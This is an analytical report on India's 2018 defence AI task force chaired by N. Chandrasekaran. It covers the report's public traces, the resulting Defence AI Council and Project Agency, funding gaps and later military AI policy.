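# What India's Chandrasekaran Task Force Recommended on AI for National Security

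## The task force and what is public of its report

In February 2018 India's Ministry of Defence set up a task force to advise it on artificial intelligence (AI) in national security. Its leader was N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata group, one of India's largest businesses. The other members came from government, the armed forces, universities and industry. The task force gave its final report to Nirmala Sitharaman, then Defence Minister, on 30 June 2018. In February 2019 the ministry issued an order to carry out its recommendations.

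No full text of the report has surfaced in public, nor has any request for it under India's Right to Information Act. In its known statements about the report, the ministry does not describe it as classified. The main public sources for the task force's recommendations are three short official texts: the announcement of the report's handover (the 2018 press statement), the order of 8 February 2019 (the 2019 order), and a written answer of 28 March 2022 to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament (the 2022 reply). These texts give a fairly clear outline of the recommendations but not the task force's arguments for them. The task force wanted a ministerial council and a project agency for military AI, better management of military data, training, closer work with companies, and a yearly budget.

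### Founding and members

The Department of Defence Production (DDP), the part of the ministry responsible for making military equipment, created the task force by an order of 2 February 2018. The full text of that order has not surfaced either, but FORCE, an Indian defence magazine, quoted its reasoning. The department expected AI to have a "transformative impact on national security" and called it "essentially a dual use technology", useful for both economic growth and military superiority. It also thought India's engineers gave the country an advantage.

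FORCE reports that the members included Chandrasekaran, National Cyber Security Coordinator Gulshan Rai, representatives of the Army, Navy and Air Force (the Services), and the head of Bharat Electronics, a state-owned maker of military electronics. The Indian Space Research Organisation, the Atomic Energy Commission, the ministry, academic institutes and think tanks were also represented. GKToday's *N Chandrasekaran Task force constituted to study AI application in military* identifies the institutes as the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru and the Indian Institutes of Technology in Mumbai and Chennai. A later ministerial answer, summarised in Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* (2019), adds start-ups and the ministry's research arm, the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO). It lists the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre instead of the Atomic Energy Commission,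 quite possibly for the same seat. One think-tank member was R. Shashank Reddy, a research analyst at Carnegie India, who mentioned his membership in a newspaper column.

FORCE counted 18 members in the task force, while GKToday's *Natarajan Chandrasekaran task force constituted by Union government* (2018) counted 17. The most likely explanation is that GKToday left out the chairman, Chandrasekaran, whom FORCE explicitly included, but only the founding order could settle the number.

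### From the order to the handover

The task force met on 10 February, eight days after the order, and again on 28 April, according to the ministry's announcement of 21 May, which survives in 5 Dariya News' *Nirmala Sitharaman Inaugurates Workshop on AI in National Security and Defence* (2018). The announcement also gives some rare detail about the discussions. At the April meeting the members considered one general method, in which software learns from data what normal behaviour looks like in a given setting and flags departures from it for further analysis. They decided to hold a workshop to list use cases, meaning specific military tasks for which an AI system might be worth building.

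Sitharaman opened that workshop on 21 May. Business Standard's *Use of AI in defence forces a key challenge* reported that she complained of a lack of infrastructure for AI and asked the task force to establish "where the defence forces are today" and how to encourage AI in the forces while regulating it. Officers of the Services and the Coast Guard took part in the consultations, as did the Ordnance Factory Board and nine defence public sector undertakings (DPSUs), the state-owned arms and equipment companies. The final report came 40 days after the workshop.

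Official accounts disagree about when the task force was founded. The 2019 order dates the founding order to 2 February 2018, while the 2022 reply, as carried in Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*, mistakenly gives March 2018. GKToday reported the founding on 3 February, and the first meeting took place a week later. By 21 March, India's Ministry of Defence was describing the task force to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

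Other recollections of the timing are also imprecise. Ajay Kumar, who attended the workshop as Secretary (Defence Production), was Defence Secretary in July 2022 when he told an audience that the task force had reported within three months, according to Rajnath Singh's website. It had taken almost five. Manoj Joshi wrote in an article for the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, that acceptance of the report took another year, but the 2019 order came just over seven months after the handover.

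### The terms of reference and the 2018 press statement

The announcement of 21 May set out eight goals for the task force, from a regional deterrent to stronger cyber defence, and eight terms of reference. *Minister sets goals for Task Force* (2018) repeats the same goals. The terms of reference matter most here because the ministry reused them when it announced the finished report.

The original government web page for that second announcement has not been found. The fullest surviving text is on an anonymous blog, under the title *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Hands Over Final Report to Defence Minister* (2018). The blog alone would be a poor source, but the text is almost certainly genuine. A news agency story from the same evening, published in Business Standard as *Report on artificial intelligence for India's defence filed* (2018), quotes matching sentences, and *Defence sector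 to use AI/ML* has the same list of points. The table compares this text with the terms of reference and splits the longer terms into their parts.

| Terms of reference, 21 May 2018 | 2018 press statement |
|---|---|
| Study the use of AI by the US, China, Japan, Germany, Russia and others | Absent |
| Study the level of AI and machine learning in India, in general and for defence needs | Nearly identical wording, as work done |
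| Recommend how to make India "a significant power of AI in defence" in aviation, naval and land systems and in cyber, nuclear and biological warfare | Nearly identical wording, as recommendations made |
| Cover defensive and offensive needs, including "counter AI needs" | Absent |
| Recommend arrangements for AI safety within the defence ecosystem | Absent |
| Recommend policy and institutional measures to regulate and encourage AI for defence | Nearly identical wording, as recommendations made |
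| Suggest how to increase the focus on AI in DRDO, Bharat Electronics, service units and selected academic institutions | Absent |
| Recommend ways to work with start-ups and commercial industry | Nearly identical wording, as recommendations made |
| Recommend requests for information, on dual-use AI, for the ministry to issue over two years | Absent |
| Recommend strategies for working with start-ups in the US | Absent |
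| Recommend the funding required | Absent |

The press statement largely repeats an earlier text, with "make recommendations" changed to "made recommendations". Both texts contain the same grammatical error, "a robust AI based technologies". The statement's opening remarks on dual use, military superiority and India's engineers repeat the even earlier founding order of February, which the DDP wrote before the task force had met.

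The press statement is good evidence for the date of the handover, the people consulted and the subjects of the task force's advice, but not for what the advice was. For example, it shows that the task force made recommendations in an area that included nuclear warfare, though a recommendation to keep AI well away from nuclear weapons would fit that wording just as well as a recommendation to use it.

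Much of the press coverage missed this. *Defence sector to use AI/ML* printed the points under the words "The Task Force has recommended", so the first item in its list of recommendations is "Studied the level of AI/ML". In August 2018, The News Minute's *India considering military usage of Artificial Intelligence for national security* relied on a Lok Sabha answer by Subhash Bhamre, the junior defence minister, to describe a report that recommended AI in fields including nuclear and biological warfare. The Quint's *India considering military usage of Artificial Intelligence* ran the same agency story, datelined 1 August.

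Bhamre may have claimed less than that. *How is Artificial Intelligence useful for national security* (2018), a page from Sriram's IAS, a coaching school for civil service candidates, includes a text that reads like an official answer, down to the phrase "this Ministry". The text covers much the same ground, including offensive and defensive needs, but presents it as the task force's terms of reference. It then adds only that the task force submitted its report in June. If Bhamre used that wording, reporters presented the task force's instructions as its findings.

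The gaps in the right-hand column are not evidence that the task force ignored AI safety, counter-AI or American start-ups. The ministry introduced its points with "inter alia", so it did not offer a complete list. The press statement omits funding, for example, but the 2022 reply includes a large funding recommendation.

### What the 2019 order and the 2022 reply add

The 2019 order is the only one of the three texts that survives as an original government document. In *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force*, India's Ministry of Defence (2019) stated that it was acting "based on the recommendations" and created two new bodies, assigned money and required training. The order is firm evidence of what the ministry adopted but weaker evidence of what the task force advised, because officials had seven months to change the advice and the order does not separate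 the task force's ideas from the ministry's own.

The 2022 reply comes closest to a summary of the report itself. Ajay Bhatt, another junior defence minister, gave it in writing to a member of the Rajya Sabha, Sanjay Raut. According to the reply, the major recommendations were to:

- integrate an AI strategy for defence into defence strategy as a whole;
- establish a high-level Defence AI Council (DAIC) and a Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA);
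- develop a framework for managing data, with a data management office and a data management officer;
- expand existing data centres and set up a centrally supported network of test beds;
- create a framework for working with industry, for encouraging start-ups to build AI for defence, and for managing intellectual property;
- hold AI courses for defence personnel at all defence training centres and institutes;
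- earmark an AI budget within the yearly defence budget, with Rs 1,000 crore (ten billion rupees) a year for five years.

This list may be unreliable. Bhatt gave it almost four years after the report was handed over. By then the ministry had acted on some of the items, so whoever drafted the answer could have worked backwards from what the government had done. The same answer has the wrong month for the task force's founding. The list also covers only "major" recommendations, so there were presumably others.

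Still, whoever compiled the list probably had the report or an internal summary of it, and seems not to have just paraphrased the 2019 order. The order does not mention the data management office, the test beds or the sum of Rs 1,000 crore. That sum also appears in ELE Times' copy of the reply, so it is unlikely to be one website's typing error.

Other sources also support some of the items. In an Indian Defence Industries article from January 2019, a month before the order, Bhamre credits the task force with a plan to "integrate and embed AI strategy with core defence strategy", the first item on the list. Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022), an official release, attributes the council to the task force's recommendation. The 2019 order offers weaker support for the data and infrastructure items. In it, the ministry gave the new agency money to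 implement the recommendations and mentioned AI infrastructure and data preparation among the purposes. The reply is the only source for the exact budget figure.

### The Commerce Ministry's task force

A second Indian task force on AI worked in the same months, and some accounts confuse the two. The Ministry of Commerce and Industry set it up on 24 August 2017 to study AI for India's "economic transformation", and it submitted its report on 19 January 2018, according to SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018). V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired it. Its report is public, and Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah, in *The AI Task Force Report*, date its release to 21 March 2018, the same day the Ministry of Defence first described Chandrasekaran's group to the Lok Sabha.

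The two panels are easy to confuse. Analytics India Magazine reports that Kamakoti's panel had 18 members, the same number that FORCE gave for the defence group. Sitharaman was also involved with both. As Commerce Minister, she appointed Kamakoti's panel, according to IIT Madras' *Prof. V. Kamakoti to chair GoI Task Force on AI for Development* (2017), and she received Chandrasekaran's report as Defence Minister.

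The clearest case of the mix-up is an OpenGov Asia article on the 30 June handover. It says the defence task force's mission was to use AI "for economic benefit" and that its report discussed ethics and named nine non-military areas that stood to gain from AI, including farming, retail and education. None of this is in the 2018 press statement, but all of it fits the Kamakoti report. *India Takes the First Step to Building an AI Vision* (Reddy, 2018) lists that report's ten domains, and OpenGov Asia's nine are the same list without national security. The article's summary of the defence report also follows Hickok and colleagues' description of the Kamakoti report point by point, starting with the task force's idea of AI, moving through sectors, challenges and ethics, and ending with policy recommendations. OpenGov Asia had covered Kamakoti's work correctly a few months earlier, in *Taskforce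 recommends establishment of national mission for coordinating AI-related activities across India*.

Kamakoti's group, not the defence task force, proposed a National Artificial Intelligence Mission across ministries, six centres of excellence for AI research, and data banks and exchanges with an ombudsman. Its report also can't substitute for the missing one. Reddy, who sat on the defence task force, called the Kamakoti report's treatment of national security "perfunctory" and guessed that the group's members had left the subject to his task force.

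## The aim of becoming a defence AI power, and the military uses considered

According to the 2018 press statement, the task force recommended ways of making India "a significant power of AI in defence". The phrase came from its terms of reference, so the ministry chose the aim and the task force advised on how to reach it. In its 2018 public statements, the ministry did not explain what would count as a significant power or when India should become one. China, by contrast, meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, as Ajay Kumar said at the May 2018 workshop, according to Business Standard.

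India's aim of becoming a defence AI power covered aviation, naval and land systems, and cyber, nuclear and biological warfare. Sitharaman told the workshop that she would put "cyber, nuclear and space" high on the agenda, though the terms of reference do not mention space.

The *Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Armed Forces* (2020), a guide for officers from Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS), appears to show what the task force said about nuclear and biological warfare. It is an unusually valuable source because HQ IDS, the joint staff of the three Services, had access to the task force's unpublished report and cited it by page number several times. The primer's introduction states that the task force "suggested its use", meaning the use of AI, in all six areas.

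However, that sentence probably did not come from the report. Its footnote gives no page number, and its wording closely follows an NDTV story, *Report On AI Use For Military Superiority Submitted To Defence Minister* (2018). The sentence and the story both contain the phrase "mainly in context of defence needs", which is not in the press statement. NDTV was summarising the press statement, so the primer is poor evidence that the task force wanted AI in nuclear or biological warfare.

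The terms of reference also asked for advice on offensive, defensive and "counter AI" needs. The primer's glossary defines offensive capabilities as those that damage an enemy's assets, such as armed drones and "killer robots", and defensive ones as those that protect India's own, such as surveillance systems and border robots. The ministry did not define counter-AI, but the term usually means defeating or deceiving an opponent's AI and protecting one's own from the same. For example, if an enemy drone uses software to recognise tanks, an army might paint its tanks with a pattern that makes the software mistake them for lorries. It might also try to slip mislabelled pictures into the data the software learns from. HQ IDS listed this second method, called data poisoning, among the dangers to India's own systems.

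### The eight goals

The ministry's announcement of 21 May 2018, in the copy that 5 Dariya News carried, gave the task force eight goals:

- establish a "tactical deterrent" in the region;
- support peaceful and commercial uses of AI;
- reduce catastrophic risk;
- picture the weapons that might transform future wars;
- help to keep non-state actors in check;
- develop intelligent, autonomous robots;
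- improve the collection, analysis and creation of data;
- strengthen cyber defence.

Some of these are vague. "Catastrophic risk" could mean an accident with India's own weapons, an enemy's use of AI, or something wider. Keeping non-state actors in check could mean using AI to watch militants or stopping them from getting it.

Several of the goals also conflict, and the ministry did not say which should come first. Weapons that react faster than humans make good deterrents, but they leave less time to catch a false alarm. This makes the first goal hard to reconcile with the third, especially for a country with two nuclear-armed neighbours. Commercial growth conflicts with the goal on non-state actors, since militants can also buy cheap drones and image-recognition software. The last two goals conflict to some extent too, because a large store of military data is an attractive target for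 hackers. In 2020 HQ IDS wanted a common database for the three Services and, in the same document, worried about theft and tampering.

### How the task force gathered uses

The full title of the May workshop ended with the words "Listing of Use Cases". In April, the task force had discussed a method that flags departures from normal behaviour. The list mattered because this method needs data from a particular task, so someone had to name the tasks first.

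The task force asked the likely users and makers about possible uses at a one-day workshop, where officers and senior DPSU representatives discussed those relevant to "their respective needs", according to *Defence sector to use AI/ML*. This was a sensible way to find real problems but a poor way to choose between them, since each organisation knows its own needs best. The speeches also emphasised different uses. S. Christopher, then head of DRDO, stressed the "mind-boggling data" that people cannot process unaided, which suggests software for analysts. Kumar stressed that machines do not get tired or bored and can keep working in dangerous places, which suggests robots. No list of use cases from the workshop has surfaced.

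Two shorter lists survive from the months before the report. In May 2018 the Deccan Chronicle, an Indian newspaper, gave the focus areas as lethal autonomous weapons (which can select and attack targets without human intervention), unmanned surveillance, intelligence and reconnaissance, war-gaming, and cyber and aerospace security. The list that India's Ministry of Defence gave to the Lok Sabha in March 2018 did not mention autonomous weapons. It covered unmanned aircraft, robotics, decision-support systems and operational logistics. Both lists predate the report, so they show what was under discussion rather than what the task force recommended.

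The March answer also listed four research projects that had already begun, so India's military AI work predated the task force. The projects included software for managing and summarising intelligence reports and a system of several cooperating robots.

At least one member, Reddy, argued in *How AI Can Help the Indian Armed Forces* (2018) that the controversy over autonomous weapons should not obscure AI's non-lethal uses. HQ IDS later cited the article when it called logistics "arguably the lowest of the low hanging fruits" for the Indian military.

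### The focus areas in the report

The best evidence of which uses the report itself favoured is a list of nine focus areas in the primer, for which HQ IDS cites page 35 of the report:

- offensive and defensive fighting power in all domains;
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance;
- quicker decisions, based on audited data;
- support work, including logistics, personnel, medicine and finance;
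- analysis of social media;
- disaster management;
- recruitment and training for AI;
- innovation from private companies and start-ups, using dual-use technology made in India;
- legal, ethical and moral safeguards that meet India's international commitments.

HQ IDS wrote only that these "could be" the focus areas, and it may have reworded the report or added items. Still, the list fills in some of what the press statement left out. The last item suggests that the task force responded in some way to the request for advice on AI safety. Nuclear warfare, biological warfare and autonomous weapons aren't on the list by name, although the first item is broad enough to include all of them.

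The nine areas are in no stated order of importance, and no ranked list of the task force's priorities is public, although the ministry had told the Lok Sabha that identifying "the key priorities for AI" was part of the task force's job. The ministry's 2019 order made DAIPA, the new project agency, responsible for reviewing how use cases were categorised and prioritised. The task force may have left the ranking to that agency, or its ranking may be in the unpublished pages.

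HQ IDS proposed a sequence but did not attribute it to the task force. The Services would first expand non-lethal uses that already existed in some form, such as cyber security, image interpretation, mine detection and maintenance. They would then add new non-lethal systems, including swarms of surveillance drones, sentry robots and, oddly, offensive cyber operations. Lethal systems would come last, and for these HQ IDS asked for attention to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It also doubted whether Indian industry could yet supply safe semi-autonomous systems, let alone fully autonomous ones.

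### Putting AI into defence strategy

The first major recommendation in the 2022 reply, to integrate an AI strategy for defence into overall defence strategy, seems to assume a single AI strategy for all of defence. India's Ministry of Defence asked for something looser in the 2019 order. It told all its organisations to recognise AI as a "force multiplier", military jargon for anything that lets a force achieve more with the same numbers, and then to embed AI "in an appropriate manner, in their strategies". The instruction applied to the Services, the Coast Guard, HQ IDS, DRDO, the DPSUs and the directorates that inspect equipment quality.

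The phrase "force multiplier" may have come from the report, since HQ IDS used it in quotation marks and cited page 25. But soldiers use the phrase so often that the match is weak evidence. The order included no means of enforcing the instruction. The ministry set no deadline for embedding AI and did not require any organisation to publish or submit a strategy. It did task DAIC, the ministerial council, with making AI adoption part of defence strategy.

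A year later the armed forces still had no common AI policy. The primer describes a need for one "at the apex level", with a road map for the short, medium and long term. In a March 2020 foreword, Vice Admiral R. Hari Kumar, the head of HQ IDS, promised a joint doctrine on AI "once sufficient traction is built".

### Projects and products

Work on individual systems moved faster. According to the 2022 reply, as reported by Indian Defence Industries, each DPSU had an AI roadmap by 28 March 2022, and together the companies had identified 61 defence projects and completed 26 (43%). By 1 August, they had identified 70 and completed 40 (57%), according to the Press Information Bureau. No later count has been found.

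Fourteen completions in about four months is impressive, but the figure is hard to interpret because neither answer lists the projects or defines "completed". A completed project could be a prototype, a delivered product or a system in daily use.

Between those two answers, on 11 July 2022, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh launched 75 AI products at an exhibition in New Delhi. They came from the Services, DRDO, the DPSUs, start-ups and private companies. The launch marked 75 years of Indian independence, so the organisers probably chose the number to fit the anniversary, and it is not a count of everything India had built. Ajay Kumar said over 100 more projects were under way, according to Rajnath Singh's website (2022).

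The Department of Defence Production (2023) described the 75 products in a book. Some are plainly military. An Army system picks out military objects in video from surveillance drones. The Sapper Scout, a tracked robot, finds mines and marks them with spray, and its prototype has an arm for cutting tripwires. A patrol boat can follow a route by itself and avoid other vessels. The Silent Sentry, a 3D-printed robot, slides along a rail on a border fence and looks for intruders with a commercial infrared camera that has a range of 30 metres at night. But the products also include a chatbot for personnel matters, a system that detects animals on railway lines, predictive maintenance for the Delhi Metro and a number-plate reader for "smart cities".

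The ministry gave lethal autonomous weapons their own category, though the book's index seems to list only two products in it. Even the Army's swarm drones, which the department calls "a potent weapon", leave a decision to a person. Their software identifies a target, judges whether it is friend or foe, and suggests a response to the operator. At the launch, Singh said that new autonomous weapons "can destroy enemy establishments without human control", but he also said that India needed to go further "so that we can develop autonomous weapon systems", a remark that fits the book better.

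This work covers most of the report's focus areas, including surveillance, logistics and decision support, but that does not establish that the task force caused it. Kumar credited the council with carrying out the recommendations, though no public source links any of the 75 products to a specific recommendation.

### Autonomous weapons and the 2026 policy

More systematic plans came later. In 2025, HQ IDS drew up a 15-year Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap with DRDO, industry and academics. It includes projects with uses for AI, according to Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*. HQ IDS then produced "Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain", the common policy it had called for in 2020.

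No public copy of the policy has surfaced, so its contents are known mainly from two short accounts. In *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare*, published in The Economic Times on 17 March, Pubby (2026) reported that the policy "formally embraces" lethal autonomous weapons. It also favours drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and software that predicts battlefield events, all under "meaningful human oversight".

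Neither account gives enough detail to show how much that phrase would restrict a weapon. In 2020 HQ IDS had stressed a "human-in-the-loop", which normally means that a person must approve each attack. Under weaker oversight, a person might only supervise the system and step in if something goes wrong. The question was still open among senior officers a month before Pubby's article. Business Standard (2026) reported that Lieutenant General Shinghal asked which decisions must stay with commanders and which could go to algorithms, though he insisted that human judgment remained "paramount".

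The other account is a review in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* by Bose, a research intern at the website Security Risks Asia. Bose praised the policy's breadth and its attention to accountability and humanitarian norms, but found little detail on timelines, budgets or measurable performance indicators. Bose also asked for more on adversarial attacks and the manipulation of algorithms. These are counter-AI problems, which the ministry had asked the task force to consider eight years earlier.

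The ministry has acknowledged that India is some way from its aim. It commissioned a pilot study of lethal autonomous weapons with the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, a Delhi think tank. In January 2025 Samir Kumar Sinha, the ministry's Director-General for Acquisition, presented some of the findings at a seminar. According to The Hindu's *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India’s aspirations and capabilities*, one key challenge was "the gap between our aspirations and the current capabilities of our defence base". Sinha added that public and private Indian manufacturers were at an early stage of building AI into military equipment, and that foreign export controls on AI components held them back.

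The study covered only autonomous weapons, which are among the hardest military uses of AI, so it does not show that India is equally far behind in logistics or translation. An official in charge of buying weapons also has some reason to stress what the country lacks. But the admission came two and a half years after the ministry exhibited its 75 products, and it matches the doubt about industry that HQ IDS expressed in 2020. An assessment from outside the ministry's publicity also supports the admission. In a brief for the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies, Tiwari (2026) examined how AI can speed up finding a target, striking it and checking the result, and identified "critical gaps" in India's readiness to use such systems, including against the non-state actors covered by the task force's fifth goal.

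## The council, the project agency and the money

In the 2019 order, India's Ministry of Defence followed the task force's advice to create two bodies for military AI. The Defence AI Council (DAIC) would give direction, and the Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA) would manage the work under it. The order provided 40% of the yearly sum in the 2022 reply.

| | DAIC | DAIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Defence Minister | Secretary (Defence Production) |
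| Member secretary | Secretary (Defence Production) | Additional Secretary (Defence Production) |
| Armed forces | Chiefs of the three Services, head of HQ IDS | Three representatives of the Service headquarters, representatives of HQ IDS |
| Other official members | Defence Secretary, Secretary of DRDO, Financial Adviser (Defence Services), National Cyber Security Coordinator | Representatives of DRDO and the DPSUs |
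| Outside members | "Eminent representatives" of industry and academia | "Eminent representatives" of industry and academia |
| Meetings | Twice a year, and more often if needed | No schedule |

### What each body does

The order gives the council seven responsibilities:

- make AI adoption part of defence strategy;
- give strategic direction for AI-driven change in defence;
- give guidance on data sharing and deal with problems that arise from it;
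- give guidance on partnerships with industry;
- review recommendations about acquiring technology and about start-ups;
- review the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured" use of AI;
- set policies, together with other government institutions and industry, to deter misuse.

Most of these tasks involve guiding and reviewing. The council's power comes mainly from its members, because a minister, three Service chiefs and the ministry's senior finance official can together settle most disputes if they want to.

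DAIPA's ten responsibilities are more practical. It chooses a common "technology stack", the software and tools on which developers build, so that a system made for the Navy is more likely to work for the Air Force. It also sets standards for how developers build and deliver AI projects, and reviews how use cases are ranked and how money is released as projects reach agreed milestones. Once a system works, DAIPA reviews the plan for wider adoption with the people who will use it. Its other duties include checking that projects are on time and on budget, and making policy on intellectual property and the choice of industry partners.

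The Secretary (Defence Production) chairs DAIPA, serves as the council's member secretary and heads the department that oversees the DPSUs, which build many of the projects. Giving one official all three roles probably speeds things up, but it makes DAIPA a weak check on those companies.

### An illustration: maintaining a helicopter

To see how the two bodies would share the work, suppose the Air Force wants software that reads vibration and temperature data from a helicopter's gearbox and warns mechanics before a part fails. The ministry told members of Parliament that AI could make such maintenance more efficient by predicting faults and planning spares, according to evidence printed in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

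The Air Force could pay for the software from the money the order directed it to set aside for AI applications, or it could ask DAIPA to pay. The order does not specify which fund should cover which projects. DAIPA would then review the project's ranking against other use cases. The Service headquarters would most likely have done the first ranking, but the order does not assign that job to anyone. It also gives no criteria for choosing between the Air Force's gearbox project and, for example, a Navy sonar project.

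If the project went ahead, DAIPA would review how payments were tied to milestones. The developers might get a third of the money when they had a clean set of maintenance records, a third when the software detected past failures in a test, and the rest after a trial with one squadron. Paying in stages limits the loss if the project fails.

If the helicopter's manufacturer held half the sensor records and refused to share them, the dispute would go to the Defence Minister and the Service chiefs, because data sharing is the council's responsibility. They could probably resolve it in minutes, but their next scheduled meeting might be six months away.

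After a successful trial, DAIPA would review the plan to extend the software to the whole fleet. The order does not specify who certifies that mechanics can rely on the software, who is accountable if it misses a crack, or who can withdraw it, though these points would matter most to the crew. The existing airworthiness authorities would presumably handle some of this. The order also does not specify whether the project would need the council's safety review. The council meets twice a year and could not examine every project, so someone would have to decide which ones to refer to it.

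### What the two bodies have done

A council that followed the order would have met about 15 times by December 2026, but no public notice of a meeting has surfaced. This is weak evidence that the council has been inactive, because a group this senior may well meet in private. However, HQ IDS publicises a similar committee, the Defence Information Technology Consultative Committee. 5 Dariya News' *Sanjay Seth Chaired the 15th DITCC Meeting in New Delhi* (2026) gave the number and chairman of its June meeting and some of the subjects discussed.

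More information is available about DAIPA. The ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the agency brings the Service headquarters and the DPSUs together to find use cases and start projects, and that it also works on data sharing, data analysis and infrastructure. This suggests that data sharing, which the order gave to the council, has at least partly moved to the agency. The ministry did not mention common standards, milestones or the ranking of use cases, but it was giving a short answer to a question about training AI models on officers' experience, so the omissions may not mean much.

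In its evidence, the ministry was also asked which policy changes and investments India still needed. It listed standards and national ranges for testing AI, open technical standards, stronger "safety, ethics, and accountability for AI in combat", a classified network for defence data and computing, and secure supplies of AI hardware. The ministry said these plans would build on the council and the agency, so it evidently still considers both bodies useful. But standards were one of DAIPA's original tasks, and the ministry was still asking for some of them more than six years later.

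The common technology stack also seems unfinished. Gowri, a research associate at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in Delhi, wrote in 2025 that all of India's defence and intelligence organisations were building their AI "in silos". She recommended a common AI infrastructure to reduce duplicated work.

### The budget advised and the budget ordered

The task force recommended Rs 1,000 crore a year, but the ministry promised DAIPA Rs 100 crore a year for five years. It also told each Service headquarters to set aside the same amount from its own budget.

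| | Per year | Over five years | Share of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised by the task force | Rs 1,000 crore | Rs 5,000 crore | 100% |
| Ordered for DAIPA | Rs 100 crore | Rs 500 crore | 10% |
| Ordered from the three Services | Rs 300 crore | Rs 1,500 crore | 30% |
| Total ordered | Rs 400 crore | Rs 2,000 crore | 40% |

The comparison depends on the figure of Rs 1,000 crore, which is known only from copies and reports of the 2022 reply. A news agency story from the same day, Lokmat Times' *AI roadmap for defence PSUs* (2022), also gives the figure, but nobody can rule out a mistake in the answer itself without the Rajya Sabha original.

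The task force much more likely meant Rs 1,000 crore a year than Rs 1,000 crore in total. Both that story and the copy in Indian Defence Industries say the money is to be provided each year, though they call it a "corpus", which usually means a single pool of money. If the task force did mean a total, the ministry ordered twice what the task force advised.

A bigger problem is that the two sums may not cover the same things. The Rs 400 crore excludes AI work that DRDO and the DPSUs pay for from their own budgets. In January 2019 Indian Defence Industries reported that one such DRDO project, on signals intelligence, had a sanctioned cost of Rs 73.9 crore, almost three-quarters of DAIPA's yearly allocation. If the task force intended its Rs 1,000 crore to pay for such research too, the gap between the advice and the order was smaller than 60%. The 2022 reply describes the purpose of the money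 only as supporting "AI activities".

The order let the council review the need for funds and adjust the amounts "from time to time". No public record shows that the council did so. The ministry has not publicly explained why it chose the lower figure. It may have wanted to start small, since it had no agency in 2019 that could have spent Rs 1,000 crore well.

### What was spent

No figure has surfaced for what DAIPA or the Services actually spent. The best available evidence is from August 2022, when the Press Information Bureau reported in a ministry release that the DDP "has earmarked Rs 100 crore per year for AI projects for Armed Forces". This was probably DAIPA's allocation, still in place in its fourth year. The release does not mention the Rs 300 crore from the Services.

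Governments can spend far less than they earmark, as India's civilian AI programme shows. The government approved about Rs 10,372 crore over five years for the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. According to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the mission spent Rs 19.24 crore in 2024–25, and the government later cut its 2025–26 budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore. The budget for 2026–27 is Rs 1,000 crore, the same amount the task force wanted for defence every year from 2018.

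The five-year period in the order ended in early 2024, and no successor to DAIPA's allocation is publicly known, but the ministry also funds AI in other ways. The Tribune's *Ensure full use of funds* reported that DRDO's Technology Development Fund had approved 12 projects in three years in fields such as quantum computing, AI and robotics. Together they were worth Rs 23.61 crore, less than a quarter of what DAIPA was due in one year. The Defence Minister approved another Rs 500 crore for "deep-tech and cutting-edge projects", and the fund's limit per project rose from Rs 10 crore to Rs 50 crore. AI has to compete with other technologies for this money.

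In March, ANI's *Parliamentary panel on Defence recommends separate budget head* (2026) reported that Parliament's defence committee wants research on "critical & latest technologies" to have its own line in the budget. If that line showed AI separately, outsiders could at least check future promises against spending.

### Hooda's case for more money and a joint directorate

In *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Military* (2023), retired lieutenant general D. S. Hooda called the council, the agency and their funding "reasonable steps at the Defence Ministry level". His main complaint was that the armed forces themselves had not prepared for AI, and he expected adoption to be "patchy and suboptimal" unless they did.

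Hooda considered Rs 400 crore a year, or about $50 million, a good start but "clearly inadequate", because China was spending more than 30 times as much. He based that ratio on the low end of an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which put the Chinese military's yearly spending on AI at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion.

The Chinese estimate covers AI research and procurement across the whole military, but the Indian figure leaves out DRDO and the DPSUs, so the true ratio of Chinese to Indian spending was probably lower. India was still almost certainly far behind. Even the full Rs 1,000 crore would have been only about a thirteenth of the low Chinese estimate. Hooda's comparison therefore supports higher spending more strongly than it supports the task force's particular figure.

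Hooda also wanted a Directorate of Artificial Intelligence at HQ IDS, with three sections. A policy section would decide which technologies were ready for military use and stop the Services from duplicating each other's programmes. A data section would pool information that each Service kept to itself. An acquisition section would approve all expensive AI purchases and write rules for faster buying, because the technology changes before ordinary military procurement is complete. The Chief of Defence Staff, India's most senior military officer, would oversee a common AI strategy.

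The argument for the directorate is that the users lead neither of the existing bodies. A minister leads the council and the head of a production department leads the agency, while HQ IDS only has seats on them. A full-time joint staff could also settle small disputes, like the one over the helicopter's sensor records, without waiting for the council. The argument against the directorate is that it would be a third body with overlapping duties. DAIPA was already supposed to set standards and review priorities, so the ministry could have given it more staff and authority instead.

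The government had partly addressed the problem before Hooda wrote. According to the 2022 reply, the Services had an AI sub-committee and a joint working group on AI. Both sound weaker than a directorate with power over purchases. HQ IDS has since taken on some of the policy work, including the 2026 policy on military AI. The ministry has also changed its buying rules. Gowri notes that the Defence Acquisition Procedure, as revised in April 2024, explicitly covers projects whose main product is the output of an AI system. AI purchases therefore have a formal route, but it may not be fast.

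### Ethical review and enforcement

The order made the council alone responsible for reviewing ethics and safety. DAIPA's ten duties mention neither, although its standards could cover both. This division is awkward because the agency sees projects regularly, while the council sees them rarely, if at all. No ethical review by the council is public.

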